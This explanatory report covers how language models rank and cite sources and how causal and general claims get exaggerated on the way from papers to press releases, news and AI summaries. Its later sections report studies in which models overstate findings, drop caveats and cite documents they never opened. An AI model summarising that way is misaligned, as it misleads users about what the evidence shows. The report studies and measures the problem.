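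Suppose a hospital announces that complaints about pain relief are rare, while 40 online posts, apparently by former patients, describe staff ignoring their pain. A model that always ranks institutions first would repeat the hospital's statement. But patients are primary sources for their own treatment, and the hospital has a reason to play the problem down. The posts are much weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because satisfied patients seldom post. A good answer would report both accounts and explain what each party could know. It would also treat the posts with some caution, since one person could have written all 40.

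### Political bias in the news that models cite

When the sources are news outlets, trusting some more than others can favour one side in politics. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024. With each question they supplied two articles on the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. They then counted the citations to each side and calculated

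CPI = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100%

where CPI is the citation preference index, and L and R are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. All five models favoured the left, with scores between 5 and 11. A score of 10 means 55 citations to the left for every 45 to the right, so the lean was consistent but modest.

The lean came mostly from the outlets' names. When Dai and colleagues removed the names, the lean shrank considerably, and when they swapped the names between articles, it nearly reversed. GPT-4o could identify an outlet's politics almost every time from its name, but only 64% of the time from the text alone. Instructions to be unbiased made the lean worse in nearly every case. Six conventional search programs given the same articles all scored within three points of zero.

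*How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) found a similar pattern. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and seldom cited Fox News or the *New York Post*. Gemini's leaning was less clear because it nearly always cited outlets outside the ten the researchers had selected.

Neither result proves that the models were wrong to prefer these outlets. Dai and colleagues didn't measure the articles' accuracy, and if the left-leaning outlets were more reliable on average, even a fair ranking would lean left. Their test also used American political labels and models that are now old. They don't recommend hiding outlets' names, because a name helps separate reputable journalism from unverified pages. The problem also mainly concerns rankings of outlets, since putting a research paper above the news stories about it doesn't favour any newspaper.

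### The dispute over NewsGuard's ratings

Developers can buy ratings of outlets. NewsGuard, a New York company, scores the reliability of over 35,000 publishers. According to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary that takes NewsGuard's side, the company uses nine published criteria, and its customers include AI developers, advertisers and consumers.

In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson explained in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (March 2026) that the agency was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers to coordinate where they placed ads. NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with such a demand outstanding. Before he became chairman, Ferguson had accused NewsGuard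 of helping to lead "collusive ad-boycotts" that censored conservative and independent media. In the order he describes his public statements as ordinary remarks about enforcement priorities.

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February, accusing it of using its powers to "attack and punish a private news organization" for its speech (NewsGuard, 2026). The company says that its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have complained about low scores, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard also put its legal costs at more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Ferguson replied that every such demand imposes costs and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed its behaviour.

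The two sides also disagree about a condition the FTC set in 2025 when it let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival IPG. The condition bars the merged company from making agreements to steer advertising according to publishers' political viewpoints. After comments from the conservative outlet Newsmax and others, the FTC broadened "viewpoints" to cover views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". R Street Institute notes that Newsmax has a low NewsGuard score and argues that the condition in effect bars Omnicom from hiring NewsGuard. Ferguson answers that the condition doesn't name NewsGuard, applies to every similar service, and addresses the greater risk of collusion in a more concentrated industry.

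In April 2026 the FTC announced similar settlements with three more agency groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. It then withdrew its demand for records, telling the court that the settlements had made the records unnecessary. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had widened the retaliation. The FTC later settled with Havas, so the six largest agencies are now all under such orders.

A federal judge refused to suspend the merger condition while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that the judges pressed him on what harm the company had suffered. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Media Matters, a left-leaning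 watchdog, has done better against a similar FTC demand. A district judge blocked that demand after finding that the FTC had acted in retaliation. In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the appeals court refused to lift the block while the FTC appealed.

These settlements bind advertising agencies, not AI developers, and no court is deciding whether NewsGuard's scores are accurate. The dispute still gives developers a reason to be cautious. If the largest AI companies all bought the same scores, one low rating could remove an outlet from most AI answers, and an error by the rating company would affect all of those companies. A shared list would also give any government that disliked the ratings an obvious target.

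### Leaving the choice to users

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, call for tools that let users "calibrate or override source preferences", and for developers to be more open about those preferences. They object that models may already be applying these preferences for users who can't see or change them. They don't claim the preferences are bad in themselves. A preference for certain journals might lead a user to better research, or it might hide good work published elsewhere.

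People can have good reasons to want different sources. One patient may want only established guidelines. Another, whose standard treatments have failed, may want to read about early trials, knowing that most experimental treatments don't work. A fixed ranking would suit one of them badly.

Letting users control how a model weighs sources would be useful only if the model followed their settings. Khan and colleagues found that models readily gave more weight to price or delivery speed when asked, but asking them not to favour particular news outlets had little effect. A setting that tells the model to ignore the publisher might therefore do very little.

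A model shouldn't follow every user choice silently. A user who excludes every health agency could get a dangerous answer about a drug dose. The model can respect the setting and still mention that the agencies disagree with the answer.

### What a model would do without a ranking

Without a fixed ranking of sources, the model would start with the evidence and reasoning in each text. The coffee study is observational, so it doesn't support the press release's causal claim, and the model could identify this without relying on the fact that press releases are often unreliable. It would then look for independent corroboration, such as a second team's finding of the same difference in other people.

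Finally, it would attribute each claim and show any disagreement. It might write that the researchers report a correlation but their university describes coffee as the cause. Schuster and colleagues mention that Shaier and colleagues (2024) taught models to cite sources for every possible answer when documents conflict.

Attribution can mislead too. If 30 good studies support one answer and a single careless page supports another, saying "sources disagree" gives the careless page far too much weight. To avoid this, the model has to decide how much each source should count, which is the judgement that attribution was meant to leave to the reader. Users who click a link to check a claim may also land on material more slanted than the answer itself. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives Measuring Propaganda in LLM Citations* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, found that answers were often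 more balanced than the pages they cited.

### The ranking that remains

The main reply to the critics is that search engines have already ranked the sources. A developer who adds no ranking accepts the search engine's order and any limits on which pages a model can open. According to FDD, many major Western news sites charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media do neither, so models often send users to state media. FDD campaigns against foreign propaganda and has an interest in this finding, but the mechanism is plausible.

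Dai and colleagues found that the search programs they tested were close to politically neutral, which supports the critics on one point. But a politically neutral program can still rank poor pages highly, such as the content farms that Anthropic's early research system kept choosing.

Treating every page alike also rewards whoever publishes the most copies. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, with each equally likely beforehand. One page, from a source that is right 90% of the time, answers "no". Three pages, from sources that are each right 70% of the time, answer "yes". If the three reached their answers independently, the odds in favour of "yes" are

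(0.7/0.3)³ × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.4

or a probability of about 59%. If two of them copied the third, they add no evidence, and the odds fall to (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 0.26.

| Origin of the three pages | Chance that "yes" is right | Answer from counting pages | Answer from always trusting the best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent investigations | 59% | Yes | No |
| One investigation and two copies | 21% | Yes | No |

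A strict ranking of sources gives a worse answer than counting pages when the pages are independent, but a better one when they are copies. Copying is also easy, and Schuster and colleagues found that simply repeating a claim from a less credible source could make models favour it.

The critics are right to emphasize independent corroboration, but to work out whether three pages are independent, a model still needs to know who wrote them and what each writer relied on. Schuster and colleagues themselves warn that removing duplicates without regard to their sources would be inappropriate in realistic systems.

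A developer can't avoid giving the model some starting level of trust in each source, and most users will probably never change it. But the developer can make it visible and let evidence override it. On a question about coffee, for example, the model could start by trusting a research paper over three news stories and tell the user that all three stories came from one press release. If a fourth reporter obtained the researchers' data and found a serious error in the analysis, the model should trust that reporter over the paper.

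## How much distortion enters between the paper and the news

Tracing a claim to the original paper is worthwhile if retellings often change what a study found, and how much a model gains by doing so depends on who makes the changes. If reporters add most of the exaggeration, a press release would be nearly as good as the paper. If press offices add it, the model needs the paper. If researchers overstate their own results, even the paper's abstract can mislead.

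The best-known measurements come from Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories about the same studies. Coders spent three to four hours on each release with its paper and news stories. They recorded an exaggeration when a release or story went further than the paper by giving more direct advice, making a stronger causal claim from correlational data, or applying research on animals, cells or simulations to humans.

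### A scale of causal strength

For causal claims, the coders used a seven-point scale. The wording below adapts it to the invented coffee study.

| Level | Example | Texts at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No statement | The text doesn't mention a relationship | |
| 2. No relationship | "Afternoon coffee does not affect sleep" | |
| 3. Correlational | "Afternoon coffee is associated with shorter sleep" | Paper |
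| 4. Ambiguous | "Afternoon coffee is linked to shorter sleep" | |
| 5. Conditionally causal | "Afternoon coffee might shorten sleep" | |
| 6. Can cause | "Afternoon coffee can shorten sleep" | |
| 7. Causal | "Afternoon coffee shortens sleep" | Press release, news story, digest |

The coders scored the strongest statement in the title and first two sentences of each release or story, where writers usually put the main claim. For papers, they used the abstract and discussion. The coffee press release raises the claim from level 3 to level 7. The news story also scores 7, so it counts as exaggerated, although the reporter only repeated the press office's claim. The reporter also dropped the age group, but that doesn't affect the score. The digest's advice to give up coffee would count on a separate scale for advice.

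### Where the exaggeration enters

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerate | Stories that exaggerate | Stories, if the release exaggerates | Stories, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 36% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 39% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal research applied to humans | 36% | 47% | 86% | 10% |

The overall figure for causal claims follows from the others:

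(0.33 × 0.81) + (0.67 × 0.18) ≈ 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.39

About 39% of stories inflate the causal claim, and about seven in ten of those (27% of all stories) follow a release that had already inflated it. Accurate releases would probably prevent fewer than seven in ten exaggerations, because reporters inflated 18% of claims even when the release matched the paper, and would presumably have inflated some of the others too. If every release were accurate and that rate held, the share of inflated stories would fall from 39% to 18%, or by slightly more than half.

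Scientists share the blame with press officers, because they usually help to draft a release and approve it. Sumner told Time, in *Can You Really Trust the Health News You Read Online?*, that at least 30% of the scientists his team asked admitted exaggeration in their own press releases. The exaggeration seems to have brought little extra coverage. Of the releases with inflated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

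Sumner and colleagues treated the paper as a baseline without assuming it was right. Some papers may be too cautious, which could justify a stronger press release, but the researchers thought it more likely that papers already claim as much as the evidence allows, or more.

### Whether press releases cause exaggerated news

These figures are correlational. Some findings may tempt press officers and reporters to exaggerate independently of each other. Shipman, a press officer, gave National Geographic another explanation: a researcher who exaggerates in a press release will probably also exaggerate when reporters call.

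To test the link, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial on real press releases. Nine UK press offices sent them drafts shortly before release, and they assigned 312 of these to four groups. For one group, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, with words such as "may" for observational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For another, they suggested adding a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and the control group received only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any change. Coders who didn't know which group each release belonged to then examined 2,257 news stories.

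| Feature of the news story | Suggestion made, compared with not made (randomised) | Feature present in the final release, compared with absent (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| Story mentions whether the study can show cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

Of the randomised comparisons, only the one for headlines was statistically significant, and that effect came from the group that received both suggestions. The differences in the last column are much larger, but they have the same weakness as the 2014 study, because press offices that write careful releases may also differ in other ways.

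The trial had little chance of detecting an effect on main claims, because many press offices were already writing cautiously. In the final releases, 91% of main claims matched the evidence where Adams and colleagues had suggested matching wording, and 82% did where they hadn't. Even if the whole 28-point gap in the last column were causal, a 9-point improvement in releases would improve the news by only about 2.5 points, and the observed difference was 2. The result is therefore close to what a strong causal link would produce, but also compatible with no link. The effect on headlines, though small, is better evidence that releases influence the news.

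### Replications and other samples

Two later studies also found the association for causal claims. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, repeated the analysis on 534 releases from journals including the *Lancet*, *Nature* and *Science*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, sampled 348 newer releases from the original 20 universities.

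| Source of the releases | Releases that inflate the causal claim | Stories that do, if the release does | Stories that do, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| UK universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |

The result for animal research also held up in the newer university sample, but the result for advice did not. Stories contained exaggerated advice 49% of the time when the release did and 60% when it didn't. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice may explain this. If a study links chocolate to better health and a reporter sensibly warns readers not to eat too much, the warning counts as exaggeration because the paper didn't include it.

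Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study by Schat and colleagues that covered 129 university releases and 185 stories. It found the same strong association, but it also found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to attract coverage. The British samples show no clear sign of this difference in coverage. If the Dutch result is generally true, exaggerated releases will account for a larger share of the stories a search returns than of all releases.

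In an earlier American study, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2012) took 100 papers from five medical journals and checked whether the press releases and newspaper stories about them included basic information, such as numbers and limitations. According to Medical Xpress (2012), which carried the study's own press release, stories were much more likely to include this information when the release did, and a poor release may have been worse than none. The paper, as quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Study: Good press releases contribute to good health journalism*, adds that releases generally influenced stories more than abstracts did. The association reports 348 stories in the sample and NEJM Clinician reports 343, so at least one of these retellings contains an error.

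These studies also give some idea of how often a caveat survives. The earlier illustrative table was based on each writer keeping a caveat 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. In their combined university and journal samples, Sumner and colleagues found that when a release included a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of stories had one too. Adams and colleagues looked only for explicit statements about whether a study could show cause, and found them in 20% of stories whose release had one. Reporters occasionally restore a caveat, which the table didn't allow for. In Sumner and colleagues' combined sample, 10% of stories had one although the release didn't.

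All these releases date from 2017 or earlier. Press offices and newsrooms may work differently now, partly because some use language models to draft text.

### How the definition changes the rate

The seven-point scale counts a move from "associated with" to "might cause" as exaggeration, but in later experiments readers didn't consistently see either phrase as stronger. They did see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that when researchers re-examined the 2011 releases and counted only moves to those two levels, the share of inflated releases fell from 33% to 19%, and that of inflated stories from 39% to 32%.

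With the newer definition, Bratton and colleagues found an exaggeration rate in press releases of 28% in early 2014 and 13% in early 2015, just after the original study attracted wide attention. The drop might be a response to the study, or 2014 might have been an unusually bad year. A figure such as "a third of press releases exaggerate" therefore depends on both the year and the definition.

Readers can also misread careful wording. In Gershman and Ullman's experiments (*Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, 2023), people who read that X "is associated with an increased risk of" Y inferred that X causes Y. A model that copies the coffee study's wording exactly may therefore still mislead the user. It would do better to add that the study can't show whether coffee was the cause.

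Overgeneralisation needs a separate measure. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, showed 101 adults real headlines such as "Exercise helps teens quit smoking". Readers thought the findings applied slightly more widely when a headline referred to "teens" rather than "some teens". Changing "helps" to "helped" made no difference. Clelland and Haigh also cite a survey in which almost 90% of the sampled papers summarised their own results with a similarly general claim in the title, highlights or abstract.

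### Distortion inside the paper

An estimated 200,000 people in the UK temporarily stopped taking statins after news outlets reported two studies suggesting that side effects were common. Both research teams later withdrew those conclusions and acknowledged that they had overstated the evidence, according to *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles shared* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018). A model that traced the news back to the papers would have found the overstatement there too.

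Randomised trials give better evidence of cause, but researchers can still describe them misleadingly. Suppose a trial of afternoon decaf finds no significant difference in sleep overall, but the abstract concludes that decaf helped the over-60s. This is a form of spin. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012), Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues define spin as reporting that emphasises a treatment's benefits, whether or not the writer means to mislead. They examined 70 trials that had press releases and found spin in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions. The most common kind was failing to acknowledge that the trial's main result was not statistically significant.

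Most of the releases with spin were based on abstracts that also had it. When an abstract had spin, 26 of 28 releases did too, compared with 7 of 42 when it didn't. Yavchitz and colleagues found news coverage for 41 of the trials. Among these, 17 abstracts, 19 releases and 21 news stories had spin, and in 16 cases the same spin carried through from the abstract to the news. The numbers are small, and identifying spin takes judgement. Two reviewers working independently agreed only moderately.

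This result attributes much more of the distortion to researchers than the 2014 study did, but the two don't conflict. Sumner and colleagues counted only what a release or story added to the paper, so an overstated abstract could not count as exaggeration.

The paper may be the larger source of causal overstatement as well. Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40% of 168 papers with correlational data already made a causal claim. Out of every 100 such papers, press releases would add an overstatement to between 8 and 17 of the 60 without a causal claim, at the rates for 2014 and 2015. Some of the papers' causal claims may be reasonable, since large and repeated observational studies can support a causal conclusion, but this suggests that going back to the paper removes only a minority of the causal overstatement.

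Haber and colleagues judged the evidence itself instead of using each paper's wording as the standard. They took the 50 health papers whose media coverage, 64 articles in all, was shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015. Two reviewers and an arbitrator assessed each paper's methods, and rated 70% of the studies low or very low in their ability to show cause and effect.

| Finding by Haber and colleagues | Share |
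|---|---|
| Papers with causal language too strong for the evidence | 34% |
| Media articles with causal language too strong for the evidence | 48% |
| Media articles with stronger causal language than the paper | 55% |
| Media articles with weaker causal language than the paper | 6% |
| Media articles that misreported the study's question, results, intervention or population | 58% |

Haber and colleagues warn against applying these rates to research or journalism in general, because people may prefer to share dramatic claims. But pages that many people share and link to may also be easy for a search tool to find. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News* (Haneef, Lazarus and colleagues, 2015) used a broader definition and found an even higher rate, with some form of spin in 88% of 130 online news items, but didn't check how much of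 it came from the papers.

### What a model gains by going further back

| Move | What researchers measured | Rate before the move | Rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story to press release | Causal claims stronger than the paper's, 2011 | 39% | 33% |
| News story to press release | The same, counting only "can cause" and "causes" | 32% | 19% |
| Press release to abstract | Spin in reports of trials | 47% | 40% |
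| Press release to full text | Trials whose benefits readers overestimated | 27% | 0%, because the full text was the standard |

A model usually gains little by going from a news story to the press release, because the two tend to share the same errors. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of Parkinson's disease and creative professions. The release and the news stories both claimed that creative jobs protect against the disease, so a model that checked one against the other would have found that they agreed. One of the study's researchers later told the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* that the news articles didn't represent the paper's results quite correctly.

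The abstract is a better place to check a causal claim, since it may still use the researchers' cautious wording. How much this helps is hard to measure because Sumner and colleagues scored the abstract and discussion together. For trials, the rates of spin in press releases and abstracts differ by only seven percentage points.

The strongest evidence for reading the full text comes from another part of the Yavchitz study. Separate pairs of assessors read either the paper or its press release and judged whether patients should get the treatment. They considered it beneficial in 54% of trials after reading the papers and 79% after reading the releases. Releases led them to overestimate the benefit in 19 of the 70 trials and underestimate it in 3. News stories led to overestimates in 10 of 41, a similar rate, which again suggests that most of the distortion occurs before a reporter starts writing.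 Overestimates from releases were much more common for small trials (46%) than for large ones (9%), so a model short of time should open the papers on small trials first.

None of these assessors worked from the abstract alone, so the gain from reading the full text instead of the abstract remains unmeasured. It is probably substantial for trials, given the spin in 40% of abstract conclusions. But a model won't gain anything from opening the full paper if it just copies the concluding sentence. It has to find the main outcome the researchers set out to test, or check whether the study's design can support a causal claim.

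Sometimes a model can only reach news stories. Bossema and colleagues found that stories without a quote from an outside expert had 2.6 times the odds of exaggerating a causal claim, compared with stories that had one. This could help a model choose between stories, but only about 7% of stories included an expert quote that wasn't already in the press release. The quote may also be a sign that the reporter had more time.

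Reading the full paper doesn't correct for how news outlets choose which studies to cover. *Media Coverage, Journal Press Releases and Editorials Associated with Randomized and Observational* (Wang, Bolland and colleagues, 2015) found that newspapers and news agencies covered observational studies as much as randomised trials and gave no extra attention to large trials with important health outcomes. A model that starts from the news and accurately traces each story to its paper could still end up with a weak set of papers, which is another reason to look for a systematic review.

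None of these studies directly measured distortion in explainer sites, newsletters or other digests. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) examined the nearest comparison, the news section of a German medical journal. Bratton and colleagues report that 45% of the section's headlines made a stronger causal claim than the paper did, even though the readers were doctors.

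If digest writers treat news stories as reporters treated press releases in 2011, they keep 81% of inflated causal claims and inflate 18% of the rest. Starting from news in which 39% of stories are inflated, a rough estimate is that 43% of digests would be. Further retellings would never push the rate above about 49%, because writers also tone some claims down. On these assumptions, most of the causal exaggeration enters with the press release, and a digest is only slightly worse than the news. Omitted caveats and details would still accumulate. A digest writer who reads the paper could do much better than this estimate, and one who writes mainly to attract clicks could do worse.

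## Whether models detect exaggeration or add their own

Opening the paper helps a user only if the model then reports it faithfully. The model's summary is another retelling, and it can drop the coffee study's caveat just as the press office did. But the model can also check an earlier retelling against the paper line by line and correct it, which few reporters have time to do.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often models' summaries state a finding more broadly than the original text does. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and the *Lancet*, and 600 summarised full medical articles.

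### What counts as overgeneralisation

Two coders checked each text for generics, other results stated in the present tense, and advice. Generics are present-tense claims about a whole category with no limiting word such as "many" or "75%". Other present-tense results counted because the past tense ties a result to the people in the study. A text with at least one of these features had a "generalised" conclusion. If a summary had a generalised conclusion and the original did not, the summary counted as an overgeneralisation.

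The table applies this coding to the invented coffee study, alongside the seven-point causal scale that Sumner and colleagues used for press releases.

| Sentence in a summary | Coding for generalisation | Causal scale |
|---|---|---|
| "Middle-aged adults who drank coffee after 3 p.m. slept 20 minutes less" | Restricted | 3 (correlational) |
| "The study's afternoon coffee drinkers sleep 20 minutes less" | Generalised (present tense) | 3 (correlational) |
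| "Afternoon coffee is associated with shorter sleep" | Generalised (generic) | 3 (correlational) |
| "People should avoid coffee after 3 p.m." | Generalised (advice) | Scored separately |
| "Afternoon coffee cut participants' sleep by 20 minutes" | Restricted | 7 (causal) |

The last sentence passes Peters and Chin-Yee's coding even though it turns a correlation into a cause, because they measured how widely a claim applies, not how strong it is. The coding is also strict enough that 108 of the 200 original abstracts already counted as having a generalised conclusion.

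The count of overgeneralising summaries mostly reflects changes in verb tense. For the older models, it equals the number of summaries that switched from past to present tense, whichever prompt was used. This follows from the definitions, since a generic is in the present tense and advice nearly always is. In one case, an abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Such a change may not mislead readers, since tense made no difference in Clelland and Haigh's experiment with headlines.

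Other changes are more serious. One abstract concluded that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the doses and the 26 weeks. When simply asked for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic claim in 51 of 200 cases and Claude 2 in 13.

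### Differences between models and prompts

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists describe new research for doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised, so a short summary need not broaden a finding. Compared with the specialists' summaries, the models' had 4.85 times the odds of a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

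The paper's abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but the figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio. If 20% of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, that ratio would put the models at about 55%, less than three times as many. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) repeats the abstract's phrase, and a model that relied on the abstract would probably repeat it too.

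The comparison with people also left out Claude, which did best on abstracts. The next table shows how often newer models (as of March 2025) overgeneralised when summarising 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested | Not tested |
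| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and across the study it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that warning a model against inaccuracies might cause them, much as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. They also suspect that training rewards confident answers, because people rate hedged ones lower. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, more highly than laypeople or experts did, which may be another cause.

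Temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, also mattered. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Most people can't change this setting because chat products don't offer it.

### What newer models do

There appears to be no direct replication on 2026 models. In the closest newer test, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty instead of scope. They gave models 397 sentences from scientific papers and asked for a paraphrase, or for a version that *The New York Times* might print. An LLM judge then compared how certain the two versions sounded. The results below are for the news versions written by the largest model they tested from each company.

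| Model | More certain than the paper | Less certain | Either change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 46% |

Gemini's errors usually made claims more certain, while GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. By the same measure, human journalists had changed the certainty of 24% of these findings. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the journalists had other information and aims. Being asked for a news story may also have led the models to write like reporters. But smaller models changed the certainty of 38–64% of findings even when asked only to paraphrase them.

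They also had models paraphrase their own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. With sentences from radiology reports, changes accumulated over the rounds, and the share of sentences that one Claude model had made more certain rose from 20% to 40%. A constant chance of loss at each retelling therefore describes the radiology reports better than the scientific findings.

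Findings by Belem and colleagues make two of the 2025 results look less secure. They found that setting the temperature to 0 increased distortion by 9–20%, depending on the model. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty helped, whereas the general request for accuracy in 2025 had backfired. Combined with instructions to keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported, it cut distortion in news versions from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors were about as likely to weaken a claim as to strengthen it.

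Singha Roy and colleagues studied longer reports that models wrote after searching the web. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for contrary evidence or limits. An LLM judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning a material overstatement. On one set of research questions, the judge gave 3 or more to 29% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. A person who rescored a sample agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true rates may be lower. Claude's good result in 2025 evidently doesn't carry over to every task or version.

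The models that wrote the reports opened few of the documents they cited (19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5). Singha Roy and colleagues therefore reran the task with the full documents in the prompt, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both.

| Condition | Luna, material overstatements | Sonnet 5, material overstatements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
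| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Providing full documents alone did fairly little to reduce overstatements, which weakens the case for simply having a model read the paper. Instructions alone can't restore a caveat the model has never seen, but combining them with full documents removed more than half of the overstatements without making the reports shorter or less informative.

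### Programs that detect exaggeration

Researchers were building exaggeration detectors before chatbots were common. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, took the abstracts and press releases that Sumner's and Bratton's teams had coded by hand, and paired the sentences that stated each study's main conclusion. They reduced the causal scale to four levels, from "no relationship" (0) through correlation (1) and conditional cause (2) to cause (3). If *a* is the abstract's level and *r* is the release's, then the release

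- exaggerates if r > a,
- matches if r = a,
- downplays if r < a.

The coffee paper is at level 1 and its press release is at level 3, so the release exaggerates. In the 663 real pairs, 144 press releases exaggerated the paper's claim, 406 matched it and 113 downplayed it.

An ordinary classifier learned little from so few labelled pairs. Wright and Augenstein's method, MT-PET, draws on the word associations already in a language model. It turns each pair into a text with a gap, roughly "Scientists claim A. Reporters claim B. The reporters' claims are ___", and the model predicts the missing word. Predictions such as "mistaken" or "false" indicate exaggeration, while "preliminary" indicates downplaying. MT-PET also trains the model on a related task, rating the strength of the claim in a single sentence, where "estimated" suggests a correlation and "proven" a cause. Several models trained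 this way then label thousands of new pairs, and a final model is trained on those labels.

They scored the results by macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels so that a program can't do well by always choosing the most common one. Always answering "matches" would score about 25 out of 100. Programs that compared the two sentences directly scored 29 with ordinary training and 47 with MT-PET. Rating each sentence separately and then comparing the ratings worked better, reaching 61 with 4,500 labelled sentences. The programs were worst at telling a direct causal claim from a hedged one, such as "shortens sleep" from "might shorten sleep".

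A retelling can change more than causal strength. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that labelling scientific claims true or false misses subtle changes. He proposes finding texts that discuss the same finding and measuring how their information differs. Wright and colleagues built the SPICED dataset for this purpose. It pairs findings in papers with sentences from news stories and tweets, and includes scores for how similar their content is.

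In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) selected 800 closely matched pairs from SPICED and asked people with degrees in the relevant fields to label four kinds of change.

| Change from the paper | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation or no relation becomes a cause | 14% | 12% |
| More certain | 33% | 33% |
| More general | 43% | 67% |
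| More sensational | 40% | 51% |

A detector that checks only for causal language would therefore miss most of the changes. Overgeneralisation was the most common change, and dropping the age group in the coffee example would be a case of it. Wührl and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models (trained them further) on labelled examples to predict the labels. The better model on each task averaged a macro-F1 of 57 for causality, 59 for certainty and 47 for generality. Larger models given only the annotators' instructions and examples scored at most 46, but these were LLaMA 2 and two early Mistral models, all now obsolete.

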